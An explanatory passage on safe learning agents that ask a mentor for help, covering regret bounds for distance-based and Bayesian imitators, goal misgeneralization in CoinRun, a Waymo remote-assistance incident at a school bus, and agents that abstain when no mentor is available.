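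The agent's algorithm stays the same. Because it never uses the payoffs, its guarantee holds at once for every payoff function with local generalization, including one that the proof builds from the transition probabilities. Applying the guarantee to that function limits how far the agent's states can drift from those the mentor would have reached. The lost reward is then at most T + 1 times the bound on catastrophe regret. Since that bound tends to zero, the average loss per step does too.

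This does restrict falls. Suppose the mentor earns 1 per step and a fallen robot earns nothing. If the robot falls in the first half of its deployment with probability q, it loses at least q/2 per step on average, so q must tend to zero. But a fall on the last day barely lowers the average reward. The theorem requires each reward to be between 0 and 1, so an owner who counts a fall as 1,000 lost deliveries has to rescale the rewards, as with feature counts.

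The rates are slow. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the average loss and the share of steps with a question both fall in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n+2))

where n is the number of dimensions that describe a state. For a million steps, this is 10% with two dimensions and 53% with ten. Halving the rate with ten dimensions takes about four million times as many steps. The agent in this theory starts with no data, and Plaut and colleagues expect that a set of recorded demonstrations could improve the bounds significantly, because the mentor would not have to cover the whole space by answering questions.

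*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had earlier proved a regret bound for an agent that can delegate to an advisor, but only for finitely many possible environments, each with finitely many states. In such an environment, the agent can eventually ask about every state.

### An imitator that asks when its hypotheses disagree

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) uses disagreement among hypotheses, instead of distance, to decide when to ask for help. The imitator starts with a list of possible demonstrator policies and a prior probability for each, then updates these probabilities whenever the demonstrator acts. At each step it considers only the leading hypotheses. A hypothesis qualifies if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it.

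The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any leading hypothesis assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator for help with whatever probability remains. Suppose one hypothesis gives left 90% and right 10%, while another gives left 60% and right 40%. The imitator goes left with probability 60%, goes right with probability 10%, and asks with probability 30%. If the hypotheses contradict each other completely, it always asks.

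The guarantee requires the demonstrator's true policy to be on the list. If that policy has prior probability w, the chance that it ever drops out of the leading group is at most α/w. While it is in the group, the probability that the imitator takes an action on its own is never higher than the probability that the demonstrator would take it, so it is zero for any action the demonstrator never takes.

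For events that are merely unlikely, the imitator's requests for help also matter, because the demonstrator may choose the same action when asked. The total probability of an action is at most (1 + the chance of asking) times the probability that the demonstrator would choose it. If the chance of asking never exceeded 1% during a 100-step trip, a bad event would be at most about 2.7 times as likely as with the demonstrator in control.

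Cohen and colleagues prove a bound that needs no such limit on asking. Let P be the demonstrator's probability of causing a bad event within t steps, and let A be the number of actions. For small P, the probability that the imitator causes the event while the true policy is in the leading group is at most about

K / (z − 3 ln(z/3))³

where K = t² × A × (24/w + 12) / α³ and z = ln(K / (27P)). As P tends to zero, so does the bound, but extremely slowly. With two actions, w = 1/2 and α = 0.005, the bound for a single step drops below 100% only when P is less than about 1 in 10^428. It establishes that sufficiently unlikely events stay unlikely, but it gives an engineer no usable number.

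The imitator did far better in a simulated travel agency, where it had to learn how an employee chose restaurants for three fussy clients. It had about half a million hypotheses and made decisions over 32,768 time steps. Across 20 runs, it asked an average of 487 questions, and no client quit. With equal prior weights, the theorem's upper bound on the number of questions is more than 10^50. The true policy was among the hypotheses by construction, which Cohen and colleagues acknowledge will often be unrealistic. They also acknowledge that they can offer no general guidance on estimating w, which an engineer needs to choose α.

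### The first open door

Suppose the delivery robot has made thousands of trips past a closed door and now meets an open one. With the distance-based algorithm, it asks the mentor for help if the edge is far enough from every state on its list where the mentor took the action the robot is considering. One answer is enough for the next open door, provided the robot recognizes the two situations as similar. The same applies to avoided and new states, including the wet landing, because neither method needs states to occur as often in the future as they did in the past.

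The sharp drop at the stairs makes local generalization harder to satisfy with a small L. Suppose the mentor drives straight on in the corridor, but doing so at the open door is certain to be fatal. Copying the corridor answer at the door then changes the chance of survival from 1 to 0, so the two states must be at least 1/L apart. If the robot's encoding puts them only 0.005 apart and the robot counts anything within 0.01 as nearby, it may drive on without asking. The theorem still holds, but L is at least 200, and the bound allows a 100% risk. Plaut and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which the cancer risk from a spot on an X-ray jumps at 3 millimeters. They argue that a good encoding would treat spots of 3 and 3.1 millimeters as dissimilar.

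The Bayesian imitator can handle sharp drops. Its recordings of closed doors fit "left at the open door" and "right at the open door" equally well, so if both hypotheses are in the leading group, it is certain to ask. But its prior can keep it from asking. With α = 0.001 and a prior of 99.99% for left, "right" never enters the leading group, and the robot turns left without asking. If right is the safe action, the guarantee gives no protection, because α/w is 10. The imitator also doesn't ask if each of its hypotheses gives the same action for open and closed doors.

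### Whether the robot notices the difference

The distance-based theorem assumes the agent can measure the distance between states perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which they describe as a major open problem.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested how well an agent notices a change in CoinRun, a video game where the player runs through a level to collect a coin. The agent learned by trial and error on levels where the coin was always at the far right. In the tests, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent tended to run past it to the right-hand wall. A second agent, trained on the changed levels, acted as the mentor.

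Asking for help always improved the results. But when the agent asked because it was uncertain about its next action, it did so mostly at the wall, after it had missed the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, and asking when the image looked unusual worked about as well as asking at random.

To find out why, the researchers trained two systems on the changed levels to decide when to ask for help. The system given the raw image asked 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, given only the original agent's internal representation, asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's representation did not include the coin. Running right had always worked, so the agent had no need to track the coin.

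A robot trained on recordings in which the door is always closed can likewise fit its training data without representing the door. The experiment used a small network and a single game, and a large pretrained model would probably represent a door anyway. The choice of representation for measuring unfamiliarity still matters, because a detector that uses the policy's own features can miss whatever those features leave out. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) has since introduced a benchmark for a harder version of the problem, in which the agent has no access to the expert during training and must decide in a changed environment when to hand over control.

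### Whether the answer is right and arrives in time

Both guarantees are relative to the person who answers the requests for help. Plaut and colleagues think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to abandon those without one.

Waymo's cars can ask remote human agents for advice. As far as Waymo's documents show, the cars don't run either of these algorithms, but one incident illustrates what can go wrong with a mentor. The US National Transportation Safety Board gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It asked a remote agent whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent, in Michigan, answered "No", and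 the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

The car had stopped and asked the right question, so better detection of unfamiliar states would not have helped. Its regret was zero when measured against a mentor who would have driven on. An algorithm that stores the mentor's answers could also repeat such a mistake at the next bus. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the car can reject advice. Senator Markey's office investigated remote assistance at seven companies in 2026. It reported that every company claimed its cars would ignore dangerous advice, and that the Austin case casts doubt on this claim.

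In the theory, the mentor answers before anything else happens. Waymo reports a median one-way connection delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad. At 40 mph, a car travels about 5 meters during a 0.3-second round trip, and about 90 meters more if the agent needs five seconds to think. A car can usually slow down or stop while it waits, but the robot at the edge of the stairs may not be able to wait safely.

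The theorems also cover how many questions one learning agent asks, but not how many agents ask at once. In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote human agents on duty for 3,000 cars. If each car asks one question an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, an average of 25 human agents are busy. If a citywide event makes every car ask every five minutes, Waymo needs 300. Something like this happened in the San Francisco blackout. Waymo paused its service, told its cars to pull over, and later began giving them information about power outages so that they could proceed more decisively. Asking fewer questions shortens the queue, but the cars then make more decisions without human help in an unusual situation.

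### When nobody can answer

If no mentor is available, a robot may still be able to do nothing. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can either abstain, which always earns 0, or follow an existing policy, which earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. The policy is good in one familiar situation, and its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. The paper's algorithm follows the policy only within a trusted distance of the familiar situation, and only where past results do not already show that doing so is harmful. When inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution, the algorithm's average regret tends to zero.

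Liaw and Plaut also prove that no algorithm can guarantee an average regret that tends to zero if every input is very far from the familiar situation. Acting might then always be fine or always be disastrous, and the agent can't find out which without taking the risk, because abstaining reveals nothing.

The delivery robot could lose very little by abstaining. If it could see the open door from a few meters away and stop, it would lose at most one delivery in 10,000 trips, or 0.0001 per trip on average, compared with 0.1 for the policy that falls at every open door. But it would have to stop before the door forced it to the edge, where standing still may be no safer than moving.
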